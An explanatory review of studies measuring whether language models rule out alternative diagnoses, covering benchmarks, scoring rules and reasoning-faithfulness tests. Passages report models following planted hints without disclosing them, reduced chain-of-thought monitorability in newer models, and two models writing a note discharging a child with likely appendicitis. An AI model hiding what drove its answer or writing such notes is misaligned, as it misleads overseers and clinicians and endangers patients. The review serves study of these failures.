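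The students with the pots show how a correct result can reinforce a bad method. In the group that received only right-or-wrong feedback, 41 students chose worthless evidence on the third problem but happened to name the correct island, and all 41 chose worthless evidence again on the fourth. After each problem, Doherty and colleagues showed a second group one more percentage that completed a comparison. The share of that group choosing useful evidence rose from 26 to 71 percent, while it rose from 20 to 33 percent in the group without the extra figure. Training a language model differs from teaching students, but a reward that depends only on the answer also fails to distinguish a sound method from a lucky guess.

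Prompts can also lead a model to skip excluding other diagnoses. Handler and colleagues used deliberately misleading requests, including one for a note sending a five-year-old home with antibiotics. The child had pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and several signs of appendicitis. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the note, sometimes even naming appendicitis in it as the leading diagnosis.

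Researchers could measure the effect of incentives directly by training two copies of a model on the same cases, rewarding one only for a correct diagnosis and the other for both a correct diagnosis and sound exclusions. If both copies had the same medical knowledge but only the second wrote exclusions, the difference in rewards would be the likely cause.

### Exclusions the reader never sees

A model may also reject an alternative without writing the rejection in its answer. Sometimes the instructions leave little room for it, as in Handler's prompt, which allowed a rationale of one to three sentences, hardly enough to give a reason against each of four options. Models also omit reasoning from their answers that appears in their traces, as DeepSeek-R1 did on MedR-Bench.

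Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, developed a measure called coverage, which is how much of the needed reasoning a trace contains. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores from 0 to 4 whether a person with the user's expertise could follow the trace to the same answer without adding any non-trivial steps. The researchers used hard questions in science, mathematics and other fields, and scored only traces that led to correct answers.

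| Model | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95.3% |

Coverage measures something different from recall, so these scores don't conflict with DeepSeek-R1's recall of 64.2 percent on MedCaseReasoning. Coverage requires enough reasoning to reach the answer, but that reasoning isn't compared with a reference list. A trace that went from the knee surgery and the clot on the scan to "pulmonary embolism" could get full coverage without mentioning dissection, so high coverage doesn't show that a model excluded any other diagnosis.

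Emmons and colleagues chose hard tasks because a model is more likely to need its written steps to solve them. On easy tasks, the written steps may only explain an answer the model has already reached. A model that identifies a disease immediately may need few or no written steps, so its trace could lack exclusions even if it had compared the alternative diagnoses internally.

It is therefore risky to conclude that a model skipped an inference because its trace doesn't state it, and the risk is greater with recent models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that its traces told readers less about what it was doing. It could also complete a much wider range of tasks without any trace. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects these reports,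 along with Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though its traces remain legible and informative.

Medical researchers often can't read the full traces anyway. Developers hide them because competitors could use them to train rival models, and because they sometimes include dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A few outside evaluators get access under agreed terms. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received raw traces from several developers for a pilot risk assessment. Davies and Bearman want developers to extend such access to accredited researchers and governments. Until they do, most studies of medical reasoning in closed models will have to score an answer or a summary.

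### Exclusions written after the answer

Conversely, a model may settle on "pulmonary embolism" and then give reasons against pneumonia and dissection that played no part in the choice. These exclusions would receive full marks and might be medically sound, but they would not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

Afolabi and colleagues tested for this by adding hints to 100 MedQA questions. When a hint named a wrong option as correct, Claude 4.1 Opus chose that option 80 percent of the time, ChatGPT-5 74 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent. Without hints, the three models answered 86 to 92 percent of the questions correctly, so the hint must have changed most of these answers. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time and the other two models' almost never did, so readers of the remaining explanations could not have known where the answer came from.

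In another test, Afolabi's team blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 percent of the steps changed the answer when removed. The other 90 percent can still be relevant, because good evidence often overlaps. If the reasoning about the woman with the clot left out the knee surgery, the scan would still be enough for the diagnosis.

Removing steps slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models, so the paper's figures don't support its further conclusion that removal improved answers more often than it harmed them. The paper bases that conclusion on two rates with different denominators. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers that a removal could correct, against 92 right answers that it could spoil.

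Xu and colleagues edited the models' reasoning, for example by deleting a step or cutting the text in half, and then had each model continue from the edited version. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. Among the nine open models without special reasoning training, asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't improve accuracy over asking for the answer directly. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning it doesn't drive the choice of answer. Calling reasoning decorative is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, because decorative text may still describe the real grounds for the answer and help a doctor check it.

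The editing test is weakened by the fact that the models could still read the original question, so a model whose reasoning had been damaged could have solved the problem again from the beginning. In multiple-choice questions, the options also provide many clues to the answer. Reasoning may matter more when a model has to produce a differential without options.

Text written after the fact isn't the only way a trace can mislead, and Davies and Bearman match each kind of failure with a test:

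- The model may justify an answer it has already reached. Researchers add a cue, such as a hint, and check whether the trace admits its influence.
- The model may need to generate the text in order to compute the answer, although the words don't describe that computation. Researchers remove or alter parts of the trace and measure the effect on performance.
- The exact wording may carry hidden information. Researchers paraphrase the trace and check whether performance drops.

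No single test detects all three, so a model that openly acknowledges hints could still fail one of the others.

### Telling the explanations apart

A faithful exclusion should help a reader predict how the model will respond to a slightly different patient. If a model rejects pneumonia because the woman has no fever, then adding a fever to her case should make it rate pneumonia as more likely. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses this idea to measure faithfulness. A predictor sees the model's answer and reasoning for one question and predicts its answer to an altered version. The more the reasoning improves these predictions, the more faithful it is. The measure would work for exclusions if the altered version changed the finding that the exclusion cites.

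For the woman with the blood clot, researchers could combine several such changes:

| Change | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The scan now shows clear lung arteries and a torn aorta | The model still answers "pulmonary embolism" | It recognised a familiar story and ignored the scan |
| The answer options no longer include pulmonary embolism | The model chooses pneumonia instead of abstaining | It picked the best match without testing the fit |
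| The prompt gives credit for sound exclusions | Good exclusions appear and the diagnosis stays the same | It had the knowledge but no incentive to write it down |
| Researchers read the full trace as well as the answer | The trace rejects dissection because of the scan | It left the exclusion out of the written answer |
| The scan report no longer mentions the aorta | The model still rejects dissection just as firmly | The reason it gave wasn't what the rejection depended on |

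Some of these results have another possible explanation. An exclusion that appears only on request might be reasoning the model did only after being asked, and a model might still reject dissection for another good reason when the scan result is removed. More than one explanation can also be true of the same answer. For example, a model might recognise a common disease and also never have been rewarded in training for discussing the alternatives.

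*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* recommends running experiments of this kind alongside rubric scores, because text that matches a reference doesn't prove the reasoning behind it. It adds that the redaction test exists only for multiple-choice questions and needs to be extended to written differentials. That will take more runs per case, because a model may list different diseases when it answers an unchanged case twice. Researchers would have to measure this variation before attributing a lost exclusion to the finding they removed.

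## Studies that compare final diagnoses with differentials

A few studies have scored models' final diagnoses and their handling of alternative diagnoses on the same patients. The largest found a gap of more than 70 percentage points between the two scores, but much of that gap comes from the scoring rule. The smaller studies also have problems, and one of the most striking figures is based on ten patients.

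### Twenty-one models and 29 patients

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work with a public website. In each vignette, the model first reads about the patient's symptoms and examination and selects the diseases that could explain them. It then receives more information in stages as it answers questions about which tests to order, the final diagnosis and treatment. A fifth group of questions covers other points of reasoning.

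Every model worked through each vignette three times, producing 16,254 responses, or 258 per model per run. Medical students scored the responses against the manual's answer key, with one student per response.

Rao and colleagues define the failure rate as the share of questions that a model didn't answer fully correctly. This rate was lowest for final diagnoses and highest for differentials, where it "often" exceeded 80 percent. In a press release titled *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where most of the researchers work, made the stronger claim that all 21 models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time and failed on more than 80 percent of the differentials.

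An earlier study by some of the same researchers found the same ordering. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 36 MSD vignettes. ChatGPT scored highest on final diagnoses, at 76.9 percent, and lowest on initial differentials.

### What counts as a failure

A differential question has several right answers, and a response passes only if it includes all of them and nothing else. Suppose the woman with the blood clot has just arrived, and a question offers six diseases. Pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart attack and aortic dissection belong in the differential, but appendicitis and migraine don't. The table scores four invented answers, giving partial credit for each disease that the model correctly includes or leaves out.

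| Invented answer | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The four right diseases | 6 of 6 (100%) | pass |
| The same, without dissection | 5 of 6 (83%) | fail |
| The four right diseases plus appendicitis | 5 of 6 (83%) | fail |
| Pulmonary embolism only | 3 of 6 (50%) | fail |

The four answers average 79 percent with partial credit, but three of them fail under the all-or-nothing rule. All four name the embolism, so a model that gave any of them could still get the final diagnosis right.

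An article on Peter Attia MD, a physician's website, puts the models' accuracy on differentials at around 75 percent and points out that the failure rate gives no partial credit. These two figures are compatible. If a model judges each of six options correctly with a probability of 75 percent, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of a perfect answer is

$$0.75^6 \approx 0.18$$

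It therefore fails 82 percent of the time. The failure rate would be 68 percent with four options and 90 percent with eight. Real mistakes probably cluster, because a model that misreads a case is likely to get several options wrong at once. Clustering produces more perfect answers for the same average accuracy, so the calculation shows how the rule can create such a gap but can't establish the exact size of its effect in this study.

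The regression in Rao and colleagues' article gives a better estimate of the difference without the strict rule. Accuracy was 13 points higher on final diagnoses than on the baseline type of question and 8 points lower on differentials, a gap of 21 points. Adding 21 points to the 75 percent for differentials gives 96 percent for final diagnoses, which agrees with the press release. Differentials were harder for the models on either measure, but a 21-point gap is much smaller than one of over 70.

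The strict rule is useful because a list without aortic dissection could be dangerous, yet a score of 83 percent makes it look nearly perfect. But the rule penalises a needless mention of appendicitis just as heavily, so we can't tell from the failure rate how many failures were dangerous, or whether the lists were too short or too long. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", which would produce short lists, but lists with too many diseases would also count as failures.

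### The area of a pentagon

Rao and colleagues also introduce a summary score, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs (PrIME-LLM). They plot a model's accuracy on five types of question along five evenly spaced axes, one for each type, that start from a shared center. They then join the plotted points to form a pentagon. The score is the pentagon's area divided by the area it would have if the model were 100 percent accurate on every type.

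The pentagon consists of five triangles, one between each pair of neighbouring axes. A triangle with sides a and b has the area ½ab sin 72°. In the division, everything except the accuracies cancels out, which leaves

$$\text{PrIME-LLM} = \frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

where the five values are the accuracies on differentials, tests, final diagnoses, management and other questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.78. (Rao and colleagues name Gemini 1.5 Flash as the weakest model in one passage and Claude 3.5 Haiku in another.)

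They argue that this score rewards balanced performance and separates the models better than overall accuracy, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. The wider separation may simply result from the formula. A model with the same accuracy on all five axes scores the square of that accuracy, so squaring alone would widen the range from 9 points to 15 (0.66 to 0.81), close to the 14 points observed. The two measures also rank the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

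Imbalance between question types has little effect on the PrIME-LLM score. Based on the differences between question types in the regression, a model that scored 75 percent on differentials would score 83 percent on tests, 96 on final diagnoses, 88 on management and 91 on the rest. Its PrIME-LLM score would be 0.749, compared with 0.750 for a balanced model with the same average of 86.6 percent. A reader looking for weak differentials would therefore learn more from the accuracy on differentials than from the combined score.

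The order of the axes also affects the result, though it shouldn't. A model with perfect scores on three axes and zero on the other two would get 0.4 if the zeros were next to each other and 0.2 if they weren't.

### Possible at first, ruled out later

To answer the differential questions, a model has to identify which diseases are possible early in a case, but it doesn't have to explain why any of them turned out to be wrong. For the woman with the blood clot, a model could list aortic dissection on her arrival and never mention it again. It could also overlook dissection at first and then use the scan to rule it out. An 80 percent failure rate on differentials therefore doesn't mean that exclusion recall is 20 percent, and this study doesn't estimate exclusion recall.

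The format also protected the final diagnosis from early mistakes. Mass General Brigham explains that the models received the next batch of information even if they had failed the differential. A model that hadn't thought of an embolism would still get the scan showing the clot, whereas in a hospital, somebody would have to order that scan. A model can therefore score well on final diagnoses even if its differentials would have misdirected a real investigation.

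Because the options came from an answer key, answering the questions is also easier than thinking of the diseases unprompted. Open lists are harder to score against a single key, since good lists may differ. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, the top five diagnoses from one model had an average overlap of only 0.18 with those from another, measured as the number of diseases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five score 0.11 if they share one disease and 0.25 if they share two, so a typical pair shared one or two. Some of those lists were presumably poor, but nearly all would fail against a strict key, including any that a specialist would accept.

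Susana Manso García, a general practitioner in the AI working group of the Spanish Society of Family and Community Medicine, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study by Rao and colleagues was clinically relevant and of high methodological quality, but had limitations. One of the main limitations is that the vignettes are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Another is that the researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the results probably understate what some of the models could do. A third is that all of the models now have successors.

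No doctors answered the same questions. Medical Economics reports the researchers' view that the difference between the two rates is "the gap between a search engine and a clinician". Testing that comparison would require clinicians' failure rate under the same rule. Doctors who judged 90 percent of options correctly would still fail 47 percent of six-option questions if their mistakes were independent. Rao and colleagues write that the study wasn't designed to compare models with people.

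### Correct answers with flawed explanations

An evaluator can check the explanations given for correct answers instead of asking separate questions about the differential. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. They used 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, in three separate sections. A physician from the relevant specialty graded each section.

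GPT-4V answered 81.6 percent of the questions correctly. The physicians answered 77.8 percent correctly without outside sources and 95.2 percent when they could use them. About 60 of the model's 169 correct answers (35.5 percent) contained a flaw in at least one section.

Most of the flaws had little to do with ruling out diseases:

- 27.2 percent of the correct answers had a flaw in the description of the image.
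- 12.4 percent had one in the reasoning.
- 8.9 percent had one in the medical knowledge.

Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that GPT-4 could give the correct diagnosis for incorrect reasons in up to a third of cases. This somewhat overstates the result, because an answer could count as flawed for miscounting the images, as when GPT-4V described three CT images where there were two.

In one case, a patient's pupils reacted to near objects but not normally to light. GPT-4V chose the right option but gave no sound reason for rejecting Argyll Robertson pupil, which looks similar but has a very different cause. Such failures would mostly count as reasoning flaws, so 12.4 percent is a better guide to their frequency than 35.5 percent, though it also includes other mistakes.

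Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. For 34 of the questions, a second grader agreed moderately with the first on the images (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and better on the reasoning (0.70). Across the nine specialties, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws. Those who answered fewer correctly may have missed some, in which case the true rate of flaws was higher. Jin and colleagues didn't grade the physicians' own explanations, so it is unknown how many of their correct answers would also have had flaws. The prompt also told GPT-4V to be concise, so it may have left out some of its reasons.

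### Ten patients with joint pain

Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, report a much larger mismatch. Their best model correctly predicted whether a patient had rheumatoid arthritis (a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints) about 95 percent of the time, but specialists judged nearly 68 percent of the reasoning incorrect.

The data came from 160 patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. Because 85 percent of them had rheumatoid arthritis, a program that always gave that diagnosis would be right for 85 percent of the patients. The researchers tested six models in four set-ups, some with access to earlier patients' records and some with two or three copies of a model checking each other. The best combination of model and set-up scored 95 percent, and several scored below 80 percent.

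Specialists graded the explanations for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. The table gives the results for two of the models on those ten.

| Set-up | Gemini 2.0 Flash: diagnosis right | Gemini 2.0 Flash: reasoning correct | GPT-4o: diagnosis right | GPT-4o: reasoning correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| With earlier records | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
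| Two agents with records | 90% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Three agents with records | 60% | 40% | 90% | 40% |

Each patient accounts for ten percentage points, so the differences between rows may be due to chance. But the reasoning scores are low in every row, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

The larger difficulty is how the researchers obtained the explanations. They first asked the models for a diagnosis and nothing else. A second prompt supplied a diagnosis and asked for reasons in support, points against and other possible diseases. The specialists were therefore grading a justification written on request, which may have played no part in the original answer. This weakens the claim that the models used wrong reasoning "to arrive at the correct answer", though the explanations still contained errors.

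The specialists rated one published explanation by Gemini 2.0 Flash as having a major flaw. The patient's pain got worse with activity and better with rest. The model listed this as support for rheumatoid arthritis, although the prompt had just stated that the opposite pattern is typical. It then named lupus, psoriatic arthritis and Sjögren's syndrome as alternatives because the patient had a rash, and rejected none of them. A score for list overlap might give credit for those three names, but exclusion recall would be zero.

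*Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, reports the same group's later test of newer models on 50 more patients. Three rheumatologists or trainees assessed the explanations. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave correct justifications for 36 of the 50 patients, DeepSeek-R1 70B for 28, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 10 and QwQ for 6. The best diagnostic accuracy was 82 percent, in a dataset where 84 percent of patients had the disease. The models were therefore not shown to diagnose better than a program that gives every patient a positive diagnosis, so the "right diagnoses" of the title are weak evidence of skill.

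*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 28 scientific fields, cites the original figures of 95 and 68 percent as an example of flawed logic behind accurate answers, without mentioning the ten patients.

### Considering the right disease and rejecting it

Ruling out diseases can also go wrong in the other direction, when a model considers the correct diagnosis and talks itself out of it. Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, measured this with GPT-5.1 on 302 published cases. In three of the four set-ups, several copies of the model played different roles:

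- In the hierarchy, a resident listed three diagnoses, a senior resident removed one, and an attending physician chose between the remaining two.
- In the collaboration, a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist gave independent opinions, and a chairman combined them.
- In the debate, a proposer defended a diagnosis against a critic, and a judge decided.

The fourth set-up was a single model that gave only its answer. Almasoud searched the other three sets of transcripts for the correct disease and defined the reasoning gap as

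$$\text{Reasoning gap} = \text{share of cases where the disease came up} - \text{accuracy}$$

| Set-up | Correct disease came up | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | not measurable | 48.5% | not measurable |
| Hierarchy | 54.0% | 50.0% | 4.0 |
| Collaboration | 51.3% | 49.8% | 1.5 |
| Debate | 44.0% | 27.3% | 16.7 |

The correct disease came up during the debate in about 133 cases, but in at least 50 of them the judge's final answer wasn't an exact match. Almasoud attributes this to the critic's instructions to find contradictory evidence however strong the diagnosis was. The critic often produced plausible but irrelevant objections, and the judge accepted them.

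The gap probably understates the problem, because its two parts were measured differently. The transcript search required an exact keyword, so it would miss synonyms. The accuracy score included half credit for a closely related disease, such as "muscular dystrophy" for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A final answer could therefore raise accuracy without the keyword appearing, which would narrow the gap. GPT-5.1 also graded its own diagnoses, but a bias in its favor would affect all four set-ups.

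The critic's objections in the debate look like exclusions, because they name a disease and a finding against it. Some of them argued against the disease the patient had, so a score for exclusions has to check whether each exclusion is sound. The debate is an artificial arrangement, and its result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 often rejects correct diagnoses when it works alone.

### Comparing the structure of the reasoning

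*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) used newer models than the other studies: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each model diagnosed 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts, which gave 750 explanations. GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a graph, with findings and diagnoses as points and the relations between them as links. A link can mean, for example, that a finding supports a diagnosis, counts against it or distinguishes it from another.

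In one graph, a model starts with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, at 60 percent. Nodules, swollen lymph nodes and the location of the damage count against it and support sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, which becomes the leading diagnosis at 65 percent. A list of diagnoses can't record this kind of exclusion. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs against the original texts and found 98.4 percent of the links correct.

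Patel then compared the graphs of different models for the same case. Two models' graphs had an average similarity of 0.488 when both models were right and 0.484 when both were wrong. Patel concludes that accuracy and reasoning structure are separate things to measure.

The similarity score is too crude to support much of that conclusion. About 89 percent of its value came from the overall structure of the graphs, such as how often findings link to diagnoses, and another 11 percent came from counting two empty categories as identical. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed about 0.3 percent. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels still had a similarity of 0.466. Because the score hardly depends on which diseases and findings a model discussed, it can't be used to distinguish good clinical reasoning from bad, and it is unsurprising that it didn't track accuracy.

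Only 76 percent of the graphs had any link that distinguished one diagnosis from another, so the extraction found none in about a quarter of the explanations. Patel found no missed links of this type in the 30 graphs checked by hand. Counting how many explanations without such a link still ended in the correct diagnosis would be simpler and may be more useful. It would measure the mismatch directly, at least for explanations with no distinguishing finding.

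### Why accuracy and recall can still rise together

All this seems to conflict with the correlation between accuracy and recall that Wu and colleagues found on MedCaseReasoning (r = 0.71, p = 0.0485). However, the evidence for that correlation is weaker than these figures suggest. Their results table gives both scores for nine models, but the published value matches a calculation that leaves out one of them, m1-7b-23k. That model had the third-highest recall of the six that Wu and colleagues hadn't trained themselves, but nearly the lowest accuracy. Including it reduces r to about 0.61 and raises p to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Three of the nine models are also retrained versions of others on the list, so the nine aren't independent observations.

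But even a perfect correlation between models would be compatible with poor explanations of correct answers. Take three invented models:

| Invented model | Accuracy | Recall when the diagnosis is right | Recall when it is wrong | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Y | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Z | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Across the three models, overall recall of the expected reasons rises linearly with accuracy (r = 1). Within each model, however, correct diagnoses include no more of the expected reasons than wrong ones. Model Z has the highest recall and accuracy but still omits 40 percent of the expected reasons when its diagnosis is correct. If most of the omitted reasons are exclusions, many of its correct answers will rule out very few alternative diagnoses.

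This can happen because a correlation across models uses each model's averages. Models with more medical knowledge tend to name more diseases correctly and to mention more of the relevant findings, which raises both averages. But a correct diagnosis for a particular patient doesn't imply that the model mentioned more of that patient's relevant findings.

Models don't always rank in the same order on accuracy and recall of reasons. After training on MedCaseReasoning, MedReason-8B was slightly more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 over ten attempts (50.1 percent against 48.0), but it recalled 52.2 percent of the reasons, compared with 64.2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. A hospital choosing between models could use accuracy as a rough indication of which ones give fuller explanations. But accuracy doesn't show whether a model's answer about one patient includes the alternative diagnoses, so a doctor reading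 that answer has to check for them.

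## When the model must find the evidence itself

Most of the benchmarks described so far give the model the whole record at once. If the model has to request each finding instead, its answer can fail to exclude a disease simply because the model never ordered the test that would have ruled it out, as the CT scan did for aortic dissection.

Completeness then depends on whether the model obtained the relevant findings and whether it used them. Researchers can measure the first as test-request recall, the share of examinations the model requests from a reference list. Qiu and colleagues measured this on MedR-Bench in early 2025, taking the list from each case report. The best model requested only 43.61 percent of the examinations. Newer models still miss many of the tests on such lists.

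### One scan at a time

*DDx-TRACE* (May 2026) is a benchmark that tests this in neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and spine. It scores models on 191 of 211 teaching cases taken from EuroRad, an online archive run by the European Society of Radiology. It excludes the other 20 because even senior physicians could not resolve their contradictions. A typical case has four sets of images, where a set might be a CT scan or one type of MRI image.

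At least two physicians labelled the imaging steps in each case as essential, optional or unnecessary, and put the examinations in a preferred order. Each test then runs as follows:

1. The model reads the patient's history. It learns how many sets of images exist but not what they are.
2. It lists four possible diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It either requests one examination in its own words or stops.
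4. If the request matches a hidden set, the model receives those images and returns to step 2. If nothing matches, it receives no images but has still used up one of its six requests.
5. When it stops, it also states where in the body the abnormality is.

The main measure of the search is essential-evidence recall:

$$S_{\text{ER}} = \frac{\text{essential examinations the model obtained}}{\text{all essential examinations}}$$

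This measure has the same form as recall over written steps, but it counts tests instead of statements. A model that obtained every essential scan would score 100 percent even if it ignored all the results.

### Two points at which a model could stop

*DDx-TRACE* also records two moments in each case. The first is the earliest turn at which the model's top diagnosis is good enough:

$$T_{\text{guess}} = \min\{t : S_{\text{dx}}^{(t)} \ge 2/3\}$$

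Here S<sub>dx</sub> is the diagnosis score, which an LLM judge assigns from 0 to 3 and which is then divided by 3. A diagnosis that misses a detail can still score 2/3. For example, if a patient has had a stroke on both sides of the inner medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, a model can score 2/3 without mentioning that both sides are affected.

The second moment also requires the evidence:

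$$T_{\text{clin}} = \min\{t : S_{\text{dx}}^{(t)} \ge 2/3 \text{ and } S_{\text{ER}}^{(t)} = 1\}$$

Suppose the case of the woman with the blood clot were of this kind, and the two essential examinations were the chest X-ray and the CT scan that shows both her lung arteries and her aorta. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Turn | What the model has seen | Embolism | Dissection | Heart attack | Pneumonia | Essential recall |
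|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | History only | 60% | 12% | 8% | 20% | 0 of 2 |
| 2 | Chest X-ray: clear lungs | 73% | 15% | 10% | 2% | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | CT scan: clot in the lung, intact aorta | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2 of 2 |

The model has the right diagnosis from the first turn, so T<sub>guess</sub> is 1. It doesn't see all the essential evidence until the third turn, so T<sub>clin</sub> is 3. If it stopped after the X-ray, it would still get full marks for the diagnosis, but it would never reach T<sub>clin</sub>. It would also have good grounds for rejecting pneumonia but none for rejecting dissection.

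### How often the evidence was complete

The developers tested 13 models that can read images. The diagnosis score in this table is the average at the final turn. The supported column gives the share of cases in which a model reached T<sub>clin</sub>.

| Model | Diagnosis score | Essential recall | Supported diagnosis | Average requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.546 | 72.2% | 25.7% | 2.9 |
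| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.541 | 76.7% | 30.9% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.430 | 71.6% | 15.8% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.423 | 71.4% | 16.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.346 | 42.5% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.302 | 59.8% | 9.5% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.289 | 42.6% | 2.6% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.205 | 52.6% | 2.6% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.192 | 50.8% | not reported | not reported |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.168 | 57.9% | 2.6% | 4.7 |
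| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.163 | 54.1% | 3.7% | 3.6 |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.152 | 59.8% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.080 | 26.0% | 1.0% | 1.4 |

A low supported rate could mean that a model was usually wrong or that it was right without the evidence. The average T<sub>guess</sub> helps to distinguish the two, because cases in which a model never got the diagnosis right count as turn 9. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 6.2, so it must have had a good enough diagnosis at some point in at least 30 percent of cases. It had both a good enough diagnosis and the full evidence in 3.1 percent. Gemini 3 Flash must have been right at some point in more than half of the cases, and it was right with the full evidence in 30.9 percent.

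In one case, the patient had caudal regression syndrome, in which the lower spine doesn't form properly before birth. GPT-5.4 Mini named the syndrome and got full marks, even though it had made a request that matched nothing and had never seen the relevant MRI scans.

The supported rate is strict because missing one essential examination counts the same as missing all of them. If a case had three essential examinations and a model had an independent 77 percent chance of obtaining each, it would obtain all three only 46 percent of the time.

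However, wrong diagnoses evidently came more from misreading scans than from ordering the wrong ones. The developers reran five of the models with different access to the evidence. The average diagnosis score was 0.39 in the normal test, 0.42 when the models received all the images at once, and 0.58 when each image they requested came with an expert's description of what it showed. With the history alone, the models still scored 0.26, two thirds of their normal score, so much of their apparent skill didn't depend on the images.

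### A differential without reasons

Unlike a single final answer, the changing probabilities in *DDx-TRACE* suggest which evidence affected the model's assessment. If the probability of dissection falls from 15 to 1 percent after the CT scan, the scan probably caused the change. But the required answer format has no place for reasons, so nobody can compute exclusion recall from the answers.

The benchmark's confidence score doesn't fill the gap. It adds the probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis to the probability it gives to acceptable alternatives, then subtracts the probability on everything else:

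$$S_{\text{conf}} = p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{acceptable}} - p_{\text{other}}$$

A model that ended with 25 percent on the correct disease and 25 percent on each of three acceptable alternatives would score 0.25 + 0.75 − 0 = 1, the maximum. A model that had ruled out all three alternatives and put 100 percent on the correct disease would also score 1. The score therefore gives no credit for eliminating plausible candidates, though it does penalise implausible ones.

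### Evidence retrieved and evidence used

A model might read in the CT report that the aorta is intact and then leave this out of its explanation. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, August 2026) measures the retrieval and use of evidence separately. It converts a written case into a patient record with separate sections, which the model has to query. "Acquisition" is the share of the reference evidence that the model retrieves, and "cognition" is the share that it uses in its final reasoning.

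GPT-5.2 made the reference lists. It received each case and the correct diagnosis, then copied out the smallest set of clues that would support that diagnosis and distinguish it from competing diagnoses. Physicians reviewed only some of the lists, and Zeng and colleagues don't treat the lists as a gold standard.

The table gives results for 100 cases from the JAMA Network's medical journals. The first column of figures shows the results when a single model had the whole case from the start.

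| Model | Used, whole case given | Retrieved, when searching | Used, when searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4% | 96.7% | 70.9% |
| GLM-5 | 62.4% | 87.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.2% | 93.9% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 91.8% | 61.6% |
| Ministral3-8B | 52.6% | 84.3% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1% | 76.9% | 37.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 63.8% | 62.6% | 15.1% |

The four large models retrieved nearly all the evidence but left about a third of it out of their reasoning. They left out about as much when they were given the whole case, so on these patients they mostly omitted evidence they had found rather than failing to find it. On the other two sets of cases, the large models usually used less of the evidence when they had to search for it than when they were given all of it. The largest drop was Claude Sonnet 4.6's on exam questions about diagnosis, from 88.0 to 73.3 percent.

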